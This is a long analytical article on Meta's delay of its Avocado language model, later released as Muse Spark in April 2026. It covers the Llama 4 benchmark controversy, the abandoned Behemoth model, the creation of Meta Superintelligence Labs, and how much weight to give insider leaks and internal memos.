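# Meta's delay of its Avocado AI model in 2026

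## Llama 4, Meta's new AI lab and how a large model is made

Avocado was Meta's internal code name for a large language model, the kind of AI system that writes text and code and powers chatbots. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, intended it as the successor to Llama 4, its 2025 model family. On 12 March 2026 the New York Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Meta had delayed the release from March to at least May because the model trailed rivals in internal tests. Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026) relayed the report for Reuters the same day in *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*. They noted that Meta planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers, chips and networks) of $115–135 billion for the year. Vanian (2026) reported for CNBC, in *Meta debuts new AI model, attempting to catch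 Google, OpenAI*, that the model came out on 8 April under the name Muse Spark. The release missed the original March date but came about three weeks before the earliest date in the Times report.

The delay drew attention outside Meta, despite being short, because the company had announced a much larger model a year earlier and never delivered it, and had since spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory to do better.

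### From data to release

To build a large model, a company first gathers text, images and video, cleans the data and removes duplicates, and assembles the chips that will do the training calculations. Llama 4's training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), over twice as many as Llama 3's, and Meta trained the biggest Llama 4 model on 32,000 graphics processors, according to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). A late data center delays every later step. Poorly cleaned data can be worse, because the damage may not show until training is far along.

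In pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in that data, and software adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. A lab that discovers a design mistake late must either start again or accept the flaw, so labs test methods on small models first. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates compute to performance, to a series of small models and then compared how much training compute different methods needed to reach a given score. The less compute a method needs, the higher its compute efficiency. However, a method that works in a small model can still fail in a large one.

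Labs can also save effort through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Meta trained Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model, partly on the outputs of a much larger "teacher" model that was still in training.

Post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools and refuse some requests. For Llama 4, Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Meta finished with direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favor the better one.

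A strong base model can become a weak product during post-training. Meta reported that too much imitation and preference training left the model little room to explore during reinforcement learning, which reduced its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta discarded more than half of the fine-tuning examples as too easy, and 95% of them for the largest model. It also said that the hardest part of post-training Maverick was balancing image understanding, reasoning and conversation. Large-scale reinforcement learning is "notoriously prone to instability", in Meta's words, which makes the length of this phase hard to predict. A lab can repeat post-training on the same base model, but fixing a fault from pre-training is more expensive.

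Internal testing continues throughout this process and becomes decisive near the end. Staff score the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare it with earlier models and with rivals. They also test it for dangerous abilities. Some of these tests come very late. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined a nearly final version of Muse Spark, and Meta decided that Apollo's findings should not stop the launch.

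Executives then decide whether to release the model, and in what form. Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, under a license. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and people can use it only through the owner's products or services, such as an API, an interface that lets outside developers send requests to the model from their own software. Llama 4 was open-weight and Muse Spark is closed. If a company wants a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, a rival's launch can raise the standard for release and make a finished model fall short, even if nothing went wrong in training. A report that a model is "behind" therefore does not show which step went wrong, or whether any did.

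### Llama 4 and the benchmark accusation

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and save compute by passing each token through only a few of them. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, and each uses 17 billion at a time. Meta also previewed Behemoth, the teacher model, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta wrote that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks, and that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once.

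Users were complaining within days. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* cites one user's test in which Maverick scored 16% on a set of 225 coding tasks, well below older models of comparable size. The models also did poorly with long documents. In a story-comprehension test by the website Fiction.live, reported in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90.6% accuracy with 120,000 tokens of text, while Maverick reached 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who headed generative AI at Meta, attributed the uneven quality to outside services that did not yet have the models running properly. Such problems do happen, and they can make a good model perform poorly.

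Maverick's average scores were better than the complaints suggested. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave it 49 points on its combined index, one behind GPT-4o and four behind V3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Those scores suggest that Maverick was a respectable model, but not as good as Meta had advertised.

Meta's advertising caused the more lasting damage. Meta announced that Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That put it in second place, just below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. Meta had disclosed this in the fine print. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), LMArena said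 Meta should have made the customization clearer. It also changed its rules. When LMArena tested the standard Maverick, it ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between neighboring models were often marginal, so the fall in rank exaggerates the fall in quality.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, counts 27 private Meta variants in March 2025 alone, just before Llama 4's launch. A company that enters many variants and publishes the score of one can benefit from luck as well as from quality.

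A more serious allegation remained little more than a rumor. An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, purportedly by a Meta researcher, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into post-training, so that the model would later be tested on questions it had already seen. VentureBeat called the post unverified and noted that other users doubted it was genuine. Al-Dahle denied the allegation, saying, "that's simply not true and we would never do that."

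Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, revived the controversy when he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The headline of Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* presented this as confirmation of manipulation. LeCun described the use of different models for different benchmarks, which suggests the practice went beyond one leaderboard but doesn't support the charge about test questions. By his own account in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had also had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

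Whatever the full truth, Meta's own scores for its next model would need outside confirmation. Kahn (2026) gave that warning about the new model's results on the day of its release, in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*.

### Behemoth

Before Llama 4's disappointing release, Meta had repeatedly pushed back the launch because the model missed internal expectations, according to a report by The Information that The Verge relays. Meta then delayed Behemoth further. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), the text of a Wall Street Journal report, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Meta first planned internally to release Behemoth in April 2025, in time for its conference for AI developers, then moved the target to June, and by mid-May had moved it to "fall or later".

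Engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth, and some staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance on its predecessors to release. They also had to live up to Meta's earlier announcement that the model outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. A Meta spokesman declined to comment. Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so the model was late only by targets that outsiders knew from leaks. Meta did not release Behemoth that fall or afterward.

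Rivals were late as well. Dow Jones noted that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5, which people had expected around mid-2024, and that Anthropic had yet to release Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it had announced the year before. Unlike them, Meta gave up on its delayed model after boasting about it.

Why Behemoth failed is less certain. In *Meta Superintelligence*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) believed that much of the trouble came from changes midway through the training run, though this was their own view and not a finding by Meta. Meta switched from public web data to the output of its own web crawler, and the team struggled to clean the new data and remove duplicates. Meta also changed the rule that matches tokens with experts. The analysts thought that this left the model meaningfully worse than one trained under the later rule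 from the start.

The other main cause Patel and colleagues suspected was the design of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. To save memory, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in much of the network the first token of a block had no access to anything before it. This impaired chains of reasoning longer than one block where they crossed a boundary. Patel and colleagues believed that Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the problem. If they are right, weak testing left a pre-training error undetected until it was too late to fix. The error also affected the smaller models to some extent, because Meta had distilled them from Behemoth and its limitations carried over.

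### Scale AI, Meta Superintelligence Labs and TBD Lab

By May 2025 senior executives were blaming the team behind Llama 4 and considering management changes, according to Dow Jones. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the entire generative AI organization.

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. As part of the deal, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Many people found the price strange for a minority stake without votes. Patel and colleagues thought the deal made sense as a way to fix what went wrong with Llama 4, because data problems had caused much of it and Scale also had a group that specialized in evaluating models.

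On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), headed by Wang, in an internal memo. Goldman (2025) obtained the memo for the Fortune article *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but it usually refers to AI that far surpasses people in virtually every domain. MSL absorbed Meta's existing AI research and product teams and added a new lab, TBD Lab, to build the next generation of models. Wang ran TBD Lab himself, and it went on to build Avocado. He was not a computer scientist, and Goldman foresaw friction between him and Meta's many computer scientists. LeCun later called him "inexperienced" in research but a fast learner.

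Zuckerberg's memo named 11 researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, likened the recruiting to a break-in. Reports of the researchers' pay vary. Goldman wrote of rumored offers of $100 million. Patel and colleagues put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the recruits' peers earned. Kahn wrote of packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including equity. None of these figures comes from Meta, and an offer is not the same as a salary.

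Avocado was this lab's first large model, and so the first public evidence of whether the spending had produced results. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called it "highly anticipated". Rajan and colleagues recalled that in December 2025 several outlets had published the code name and a first-quarter target. The Decoder gave a wider window, the first half of 2026, so a release in April or May would not have been late by that measure.

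## What unnamed insiders told reporters

Most of what outsiders knew about Avocado before its release came from unnamed people with inside knowledge of Meta. The most important account is Eli Tan's New York Times report of 12 March 2026. The blogger Low (2026) reposted its text in *Meta's New AI Release Delayed As Performance Lags Google, OpenAI, Anthropic*, and the excerpts in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* match that text almost word for word.

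### The claims in the Times report

Tan had three sources for the report as a whole, but fewer for some of its claims.

| Claim | People Tan cited |
|---|---|
| In internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, Avocado fell short of leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Three |
| Mark Zuckerberg looked increasingly unlikely to meet the goal he gave in July 2025, of models that would "push the frontier in the next year or so" | Three |
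| Avocado did better than Meta's previous model and Google's Gemini 2.5 | Two |
| Avocado did worse than Gemini 3.0 | Two |
| Meta therefore moved the release from March to at least May | "The people" (two or three) |
| Leaders of Meta's AI division discussed licensing Gemini temporarily, but had decided nothing | "The people" (two or three) |
| TBD Lab chose a mid-March release date in January, as post-training began | Two |
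| In summer 2025 Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang leaned toward a closed model | Two |
| Wang clashed with two other executives over how the new models should improve Meta's advertising business | None |

Tan attributed the comparison with Gemini to "two of the people" and then the new date to "the people", which could mean the same two or all three. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* attributed the date to three people, as most summaries did. The difference is small, but the delay is the central claim, and it may have two sources instead of three.

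The claim about Zuckerberg's goal is a forecast. "The next year or so" from July 2025 had at least four months left, and Tan also cited AI experts who thought Meta could still catch up.

Tan said nothing about the three people except that they were not authorized to discuss confidential matters. It would help to know where they worked, because few people could have seen the tests firsthand. TBD Lab had only around 100 employees. According to CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025), which also relied on unnamed people, the lab's employees worked near Zuckerberg's office and were not on Workplace, the internal social network where Meta's staff traditionally shared their work. Someone outside the lab may well have learned the results from a colleague.

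Relations between the lab and the rest of the company were also poor. Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, lost oversight of the AI division after Llama 4, CNBC reported. Wang had clashed with Cox and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, over advertising. Disputes like these give people a reason to talk to reporters, and some of them a reason to dwell on bad news, but Tan's report doesn't link the leak to either side.

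I still expect insiders to be right about a plan. People in a company often know which date a team is working toward and what its executives are arguing about, and a reporter can check one person's account against another's. Agreement among two or three people is decent evidence that in mid-March Meta intended to wait until at least May.

The same people's accounts are much weaker evidence about the model itself. Tan's report contains no scores and does not identify the tests or the version of Avocado tested. "Fallen short" could mean a gap of one point or twenty. Results also depend on how long testers let each model reason and which tools they allow it, and only Meta's staff knew those settings.

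The version matters because Avocado was still changing, and a result from early March might not hold in April. TBD Lab finished pre-training at the end of 2025 and began post-training in January, so the model was at most about ten weeks into post-training, the phase that does most to teach reasoning and coding.

The comparison with Google's models is the most informative part of the report because it at least gives a range. Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3.0 that November, so a model that fell between them was four to twelve months behind Google by March 2026, at least on these tests. A four-month gap would have made Avocado a respectable model that had missed the latest round of releases, while a twelve-month gap would have been a poor result for the most expensive recruiting drive in the industry.

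Later reporting supports the claim about coding. In June 2026, after the model's release, several employees told the Financial Times for *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* that staff who tried Muse Spark for software development still preferred Anthropic's Claude. That preference is based on use rather than test scores, but it concerns the finished model and comes from people who had access to both systems. The newspaper also reported praise for Muse Spark's visual understanding, which doesn't contradict Tan's list because that covers only reasoning, coding and writing.

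### Whether Reuters had a separate source

Reuters' first story, *Meta delays rollout of new AI model, NYT reports* (Rajan, 2026), said Reuters could not immediately verify the Times report. In a longer version dated the same day, Rajan and colleagues cited one "person familiar with the matter", who placed Avocado's performance between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 and expected the launch in May or June.

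The Reuters source may be a fourth witness or one of Tan's three. Reuters did not say whether its source had also spoken to the Times, and Tan's three were the obvious people to be talking about Avocado that day. The source also placed the model between the same two Gemini versions, which someone could have done from knowing the test results or from having just read the Times. Even a different employee might have heard the results from the same colleague.

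The only new detail is the mention of June, which turns "at least May" into a two-month window. This suggests that the source knew something about the schedule, though one of Tan's sources could just as easily have supplied it. The Reuters report makes it less likely that Tan misunderstood the sources. It is very little evidence that the sources were right about the tests, because two reporters who speak to the same person will agree even when that person is mistaken.

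### How late Avocado was

Some of the people who spoke to CNBC for its report of 9 December 2025 said many inside Meta had expected Avocado before the end of that year, but the company now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. They said the model was still going through performance tests meant to ensure a good reception. A Meta spokesperson denied any meaningful change in timing.

The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave a looser date from Bloomberg's sources, putting the debut at "sometime next spring". Calendar spring begins around 20 March and the first quarter ends on 31 March, so the two reported windows overlap by less than two weeks. The reports may describe different plans, or Bloomberg's sources may have been speaking loosely.

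The length of the delay depends on which of these dates it is counted from. The table shows the delay to 1 May, the earliest date consistent with the March reports, and to the actual release on 8 April.

| Starting point | Expected release | Delay to 1 May | Delay to 8 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, 9 December 2025: what many staff had expected | End of 2025 | About 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| CNBC, 9 December 2025: the plan by then | First quarter of 2026 | About 4 weeks | 8 days |
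| Bloomberg Law, 10 December 2025 | "Next spring" | None | None |
| New York Times, 12 March 2026: the lab's target from January | Mid-March 2026 | About 7 weeks | About 3 weeks |

Mid-March is the best date from which to measure the delay. TBD Lab chose it after finishing pre-training, when the largest technical uncertainty had passed, and two people confirmed it to Tan. Meta was heading for a delay of at least seven weeks, but the actual delay was about three. By comparison, Behemoth slipped for months and never came out.

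The end-of-2025 date is much weaker, because it was an expectation among staff, not a schedule. Later coverage dropped that qualification. Chang and Hsiao's DigiTimes article, *Meta reportedly delays Llama successor, shifts to closed-source AI amid internal reorganization*, described Avocado as "originally planned" for release by the end of 2025. In March, heise online's *Dissatisfied with performance* similarly turned "at least May" into a release two months later than planned. "At least May" sets no upper limit, and 1 May is only about six or seven weeks after mid-March.

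Tan's chronology also casts doubt on the 2025 date. If pre-training ended only at the close of the year, Avocado could not have been ready for release in December, because all of post-training remained. Either the staff who expected a 2025 release were too optimistic, or pre-training ran late. If it ran late, the trouble began months before the tests Tan described, but neither CNBC nor the Times reported a target date for the end of pre-training.

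The insiders' accounts also do not explain why Meta released the model more than three weeks before May. The plan may have changed after 12 March because the model improved or because executives accepted a lower standard. The sources may also have presented a cautious estimate as a decision. In any of these cases, the sources could have been honest and the reporting accurate.

### Licensing Gemini

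The Times's sources said Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini, a direct rival's model, to power Meta's AI products. This was the most embarrassing claim in the report, but it is easy to read too much into. Companies discuss many arrangements that they never make, and the same sources stressed that Meta had reached no decision.

TMTPost's *Meta May Launch New AI Model ‘Avocado’ Early Next Year* (2025) recalled reports from June 2025 that executives, including Zuckerberg, had already discussed investing less in Llama and perhaps adopting models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Vibes, Meta's feed of AI-generated videos, relied on outside models from Black Forest Labs and Midjourney when it launched in September 2025, according to CNBC.

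There is some evidence that Meta was already using Gemini on a small scale. TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango Agent, and more*, a post on a website that looks for unreleased features in AI products, described signs in the Meta AI interface that the company was still sending some requests to Gemini. This would not contradict the Times, because a company can test a rival's model on a limited number of requests without having agreed to run its main assistant on it.

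The talks suggest that Meta's leaders thought users would notice the difference between Gemini and Meta's own models. Without that difference, a temporary license would make little sense, since it would be expensive and embarrassing. The account of the talks fits the reported test results, but it probably comes from the same people, so it can't confirm them independently.

### Training on rivals' models

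Bloomberg's sources also said that Meta's TBD Lab was distilling from competitors' open-weight models to build Avocado. The models were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Inside Meta’s gamble on monetizable AI tech*, the Los Angeles Times printing of the Bloomberg report (Wagner and Griffin, 2025).

The Financial Times partly confirmed this six months later. It reported that Meta had trained Muse Spark using some third-party open-source models, including Chinese ones, but did not name them. Some insiders compared aspects of Muse Spark with DeepSeek's latest model. Others disputed how similar the two were, and the newspaper did not resolve the disagreement.

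This was awkward for Meta. According to CNBC, some of its employees had been upset that DeepSeek's R1 model incorporated parts of Llama's architecture, and saw this as an argument against giving models away. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* pointed out that the use of Chinese technology also conflicted with Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship.

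The reporting is not enough to blame distillation for Avocado's shortfall. A student model can inherit its teacher's weaknesses, as the smaller Llama 4 models apparently did from Behemoth, and Gemma and gpt-oss were not their makers' strongest models. But Wagner and Griffin described distillation as only part of the training process and did not say how large a part. If Meta used it for a narrow purpose, such as producing practice problems with worked answers, it could have had little effect on the finished model or even improved it.

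### What insiders said about the causes

The Times report attributed the delay to weak test results but did not explain why the results were weak. The Financial Times account comes closest to an explanation. Its author, Hannah Murphy, interviewed current and former Meta employees and associates of Wang. (Readers may also meet it as Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which is the same article under another headline and not a second investigation.)

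Several people told Murphy that TBD Lab had struggled with research efforts that included an entirely new codebase for training models. This software feeds data to thousands of chips, divides the calculations among them and saves the model's progress. Errors in it can waste weeks of computing or damage a model without anyone noticing at first. People familiar with the project said the lab eventually built Muse Spark partly with existing infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4.

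This could plausibly explain a late or disappointing model. A lab that spends months on new software and then returns to the old software loses time and inherits any flaws in the old material. The SemiAnalysis researchers had blamed much of Llama 4's trouble on its data. But Murphy did not report when the codebase ran into trouble or which datasets the lab reused, and none of the people quoted connected either problem with the March delay. If the trouble came in 2025, it would better explain why the model missed its expected release that year than why it slipped in the final weeks.

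The reuse of Llama code also caused resentment. Wang later suggested that the lab had developed Muse Spark "from scratch", which irritated some people who thought the Llama team deserved credit. Wang had an interest in stressing how much was new, and these critics had the opposite interest.

Departures may have slowed the work too. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left for OpenAI after seven months, and Tan reported that a handful of researchers had left before Avocado's release. That is a small share of 100 researchers, but it could still matter if one of them ran a critical part of the training. Neither newspaper described how the departures affected the work.

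Executives also disagreed about priorities. Wang wanted to advance the models, while some other leaders cared more about releasing AI products quickly, according to people familiar with their discussions. If so, Meta may have delayed Avocado partly because the person in charge of it was willing to wait for a better model. One former employee gave Murphy nearly the opposite impression, complaining that Wang, Zuckerberg and the lab "set a pretty low bar for Muse Spark internally and externally". Both accounts could be true if the standard fell between March and April, but no one quoted in the article said it did.

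Russ Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and formerly Meta's vice-president of AI research, spoke under his own name and called the amount of work the lab had done in a short time "very impressive". The lab had existed for only about six months when it finished pre-training Avocado. Producing a model four to twelve months behind Google's in that time is not an obvious failure for a new team, although Meta had paid for something better.

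CNBC noted that Google unveiled Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, while Avocado was still in pre-training. If Avocado had come out in October 2025 with the abilities Tan's sources described, it would have beaten Google's best model at the time. Much of the reported shortfall may therefore be due to rivals releasing better models before Avocado was ready.

### The reported Avocado variants

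In late March several websites reported that Meta was testing multiple versions of Avocado at once. The original post, which TestingCatalog published on 29 March, was based on a menu for choosing models that it found in the Meta AI interface, not on insiders. The menu listed Avocado 9B, Avocado Mango, Avocado TOMM (short for "Tool of many models") and Avocado Thinking 5.6.

The claim changed as others repeated it. AIGazine credited the discovery to Wes Roth instead and listed three variants. It left out Mango and TOMM and added Paricado, which TestingCatalog treated as a separate family of models.

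The original is reasonable evidence that the labels existed, but poor evidence of what they meant. TestingCatalog took "9B" to mean nine billion parameters and Mango to be an image-generating version of Avocado, whereas Tan's report described Mango as a separate image and video model. It is also impossible to tell from names on a menu whether Meta intended to release the models or how they compared with Gemini.

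A second post, TestingCatalog's *Meta tests Paricado model family, Health, and Document agents* (2026), was more useful. Published on 2 April, it reported that the site had sent prompts to three Avocado variants and received answers that differed from Llama 4's. It concluded that Meta's new models were further along than public reporting suggested. Meta released Muse Spark six days later, so the site was a better guide to the timing than the unnamed insiders.

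## What Meta's memos and executives said

Meta's managers and executives described Avocado more favorably than the unnamed insiders did. Most of their statements have a named speaker and a date, so readers can compare them with later events. But the speakers all worked for Meta, and they gave no benchmark scores in public before the release.

### Megan Fu's memo on the base model

The best-known internal document about Avocado is a memo by Megan Fu, a product manager at MSL. The Information, a subscription news site, made it public in an exclusive titled *Meta Memo*. Wallstreetcn's summary of that story, *Meta's next-generation AI model Avocado has completed pre-training* (2026), dates the memo to 20 January 2026 and the story to 4 February.

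Fu told some of Meta's employees that Avocado had finished pre-training and was the company's "most capable pre-trained base model" so far. Fu was comparing Avocado with Meta's earlier base models, the latest of which belonged to Llama 4, but The Information's headline shortened the phrase to "Most Capable". On its own, Fu's claim meant only that the new lab had improved on a disappointing predecessor.

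Fu's statement that Avocado beat the leading open-weight base models is more informative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their best models, so Meta could not include those in the test. Fu therefore could not have known whether Avocado's base model was better or worse than Gemini 3's.

Fu also wrote that Avocado could compete with leading finished models in knowledge, visual perception and multilingual tasks, even though it had not yet gone through post-training. These skills come mostly from pre-training, whereas reasoning and coding depend much more on post-training. After the release, the newsletter Understanding AI called post-training a "subtle art" at which Anthropic and OpenAI excel, and suspected that Muse Spark's strong benchmark scores overstated its real-world usefulness.

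"Compete with" is also vague, because it could describe a model that wins half the comparisons or one that loses most of them by a few points.

Fu had a reason to encourage her colleagues. According to CNBC, MSL had cut 600 jobs in October 2025, and 70-hour weeks had become normal across Meta's AI teams. But some of those colleagues could presumably check the results, and a false claim would have damaged her credibility with them. Her memo is decent evidence that pre-training was over by 20 January and had gone reasonably well, but much weaker evidence about how Avocado compared with the best models from other labs.

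### What the efficiency figures mean

According to an earlier memo, from mid-December 2025, Avocado was ten times as compute-efficient as Maverick on text and more than a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* presented these figures and Fu's claims as if they came from one document. The article attributed the gains to better training data, improvements to the technical foundation and changes to the training method.

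A tenfold gain in efficiency means that Avocado's method reaches the same score as Maverick with a tenth of the compute. If Maverick took 1,000 units of compute to get 60 points on some test, the new method would take 100. A model trained with those 100 units would be no better than Maverick.

The finished model's quality depends on how Meta uses the compute it saves. If Meta uses the full 1,000 units, the model should get the score that Maverick's method would have reached with 10,000, provided the gain holds at the larger scale. That score may not be much higher than the one Maverick's method would reach with 1,000, because returns on compute diminish. For example, if a model's prediction error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an illustrative value, ten times the compute would reduce the error by only about 11%. Whether users would notice that reduction depends on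 the task.

The figures also leave out other companies. If a rival needed only C/30 to reach the same score, and both labs spent the same amount, Meta would have the equivalent of a third of the rival's compute despite its tenfold gain. Like Meta, other labs had had eight months to improve since Maverick came out in April 2025.

Behemoth is an even weaker baseline. Meta never released it, and the SemiAnalysis researchers blamed its troubles on messy data and design mistakes, so a method could be a hundred times more efficient than Behemoth's without being exceptional.

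If Avocado was ten times as efficient as Maverick and over a hundred times as efficient as Behemoth on the same tests, Maverick must have been over ten times as efficient as Behemoth, its teacher model. That gap is odd, but distillation may explain part of it. If Meta left Behemoth's training compute out of Maverick's total, Maverick would appear more efficient than it was. The same accounting could overstate Avocado's efficiency, since Avocado reportedly learned from models that Google, OpenAI and Alibaba had trained.

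According to the Times's sources, pre-training ended only at the close of 2025, so Meta did not yet have the completed base model at the time of the mid-December memo. The memo's figures may have come from an unfinished version or from small test models. Meta later said it had used small models to measure the efficiency it claimed at the release. Results from small models do not always carry over to large ones.

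### From "push the frontier" to "good"

Zuckerberg set the public goal on Meta's earnings call in July 2025, when MSL was about a month old. According to the transcript published by Meta (2025), he said the company was developing a next generation of models to "push the frontier in the next year or so" and was "making good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2". Neither Llama model seems to have come out before Muse Spark, since Fortune (2026) described Llama 4 as Meta's last AI model on the day Muse Spark appeared.

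He remained upbeat in October, telling investors that the lab was "off to a strong start", CNBC reported. In December, responding to CNBC's account of a slipping schedule, a Meta spokesperson said that training was "going according to plan" and had seen "no meaningful timing changes". The denial may have been accurate, though eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* described it as "putting on a brave face". The spokesperson was talking about training, and Meta had announced no release date that could have changed. If the 2025 date was only a hope among the staff, as CNBC's wording suggests, the spokesperson and the insiders could both have been right.

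The statement's other claim, that training was going to plan, is more doubtful. Several people later told the Financial Times that the lab had struggled with a new codebase for training. If those difficulties came before December, training had not gone entirely to plan, unless the plan allowed for setbacks.

On 21 January 2026, one day after the date on Fu's memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, spoke to reporters at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said MSL had delivered its first high-profile models internally that month and called them "very good", according to Khaleej Times' *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* (2026). He did not name the models, but Avocado was almost certainly one of them, because Fu had just announced the end of its pre-training.

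Bosworth qualified his "very good" by saying there was "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training" before a model was "usable internally and by consumers". He was speaking about AI development in general, but Meta's model was at that stage. The phrase "usable internally" suggests that Meta's own staff could not yet rely on the new models for their work.

Bosworth probably didn't praise Wang's lab out of friendship, since the Times later named him as one of two executives who had clashed with Wang over advertising. But he did have an interest in defending the company's spending. Storyboard18 quoted him calling 2025 a "tremendously chaotic year" in which Meta built infrastructure and secured electricity for AI, and he said those efforts were starting to produce results.

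Zuckerberg was more restrained a week later. On the 28 January earnings call, he said he expected the lab's first models to be "good" but, more importantly, to show "the rapid trajectory that we're on" (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2026). He expected Meta to then "steadily push the frontier" with further releases during the year.

That was a lower target than the one Zuckerberg had set in July, when the new generation of models was supposed to push the frontier. Now the first model only had to be good, and its successors would push the frontier. He lowered expectations six weeks before the Times report, when he had presumably already heard about the favorable base-model results. He may have doubted that post-training would close the gap with rivals, or he may have learned from Llama 4 not to promise too much.

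Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg about the lab's progress and the path to a frontier model in 2026, and Zuckerberg replied that he had little to add. He said "some of the early indicators look positive", but that Meta was not building the lab "to ship like one model or one product". He told another analyst that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling". He promised models "over the coming months" but gave no dates, so the March delay broke no public commitment.

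Executives on earnings calls have reasons to encourage investors, but also to avoid promises that might later look misleading. Zuckerberg also needed to justify the $115–135 billion spending plan that Meta announced on the same call. His modesty about the first model is more credible than his optimism about the later ones because it did not help him justify the spending.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the call that demand for compute inside Meta had grown faster than supply, and that the shortage would probably last through much of 2026. The shortage could slow any large AI project, but Li did not connect it with Avocado, and Meta may well have given its most important model priority for chips.

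When the Times report appeared on 12 March, Meta's spokesperson gave Reuters almost the same line that Zuckerberg had used in January, and added that people would see "what we've been cooking very soon". The spokesperson did not dispute the test results, the new date or the talks about licensing Gemini. Meta had denied a less damaging report of a delay in December, so the lack of a denial in March modestly supports the Times report. It does not confirm the report, because companies often decline to discuss leaks whether or not they are accurate.

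"Very soon" turned out to be fair, since Muse Spark came out 27 days after the statement. The insiders' earliest date was 50 days after it. The spokesperson may have known about an April plan that the Times's sources had not heard of, but a press officer could also have described a May release as "very soon."

### Whether the memos contradict the March report

The Decoder took the January news as a sign of a comeback, then reported five weeks later that Avocado could not keep up with Google and OpenAI. The claims behind the two headlines concern different things, so both can be true.

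| | Fu's memo, 20 January | Times report, 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of Avocado | Base model, before post-training | Later version, about two months into post-training |
| Models compared | Open-weight base models, plus finished models on some skills | Finished models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Skills | Knowledge, visual perception, languages | Reasoning, coding, writing |
| Result | Better than the base models, competitive with the finished ones | Behind the leaders, between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0 |

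No skill appears in both lists. A model can know many facts, read images well and handle dozens of languages while still writing worse code than its competitors. The two accounts come closest to overlapping on how Avocado compares with Meta's other models, and there they agree. Fu called Avocado Meta's best base model, and two of the Times's sources said that it outperformed the company's previous model.

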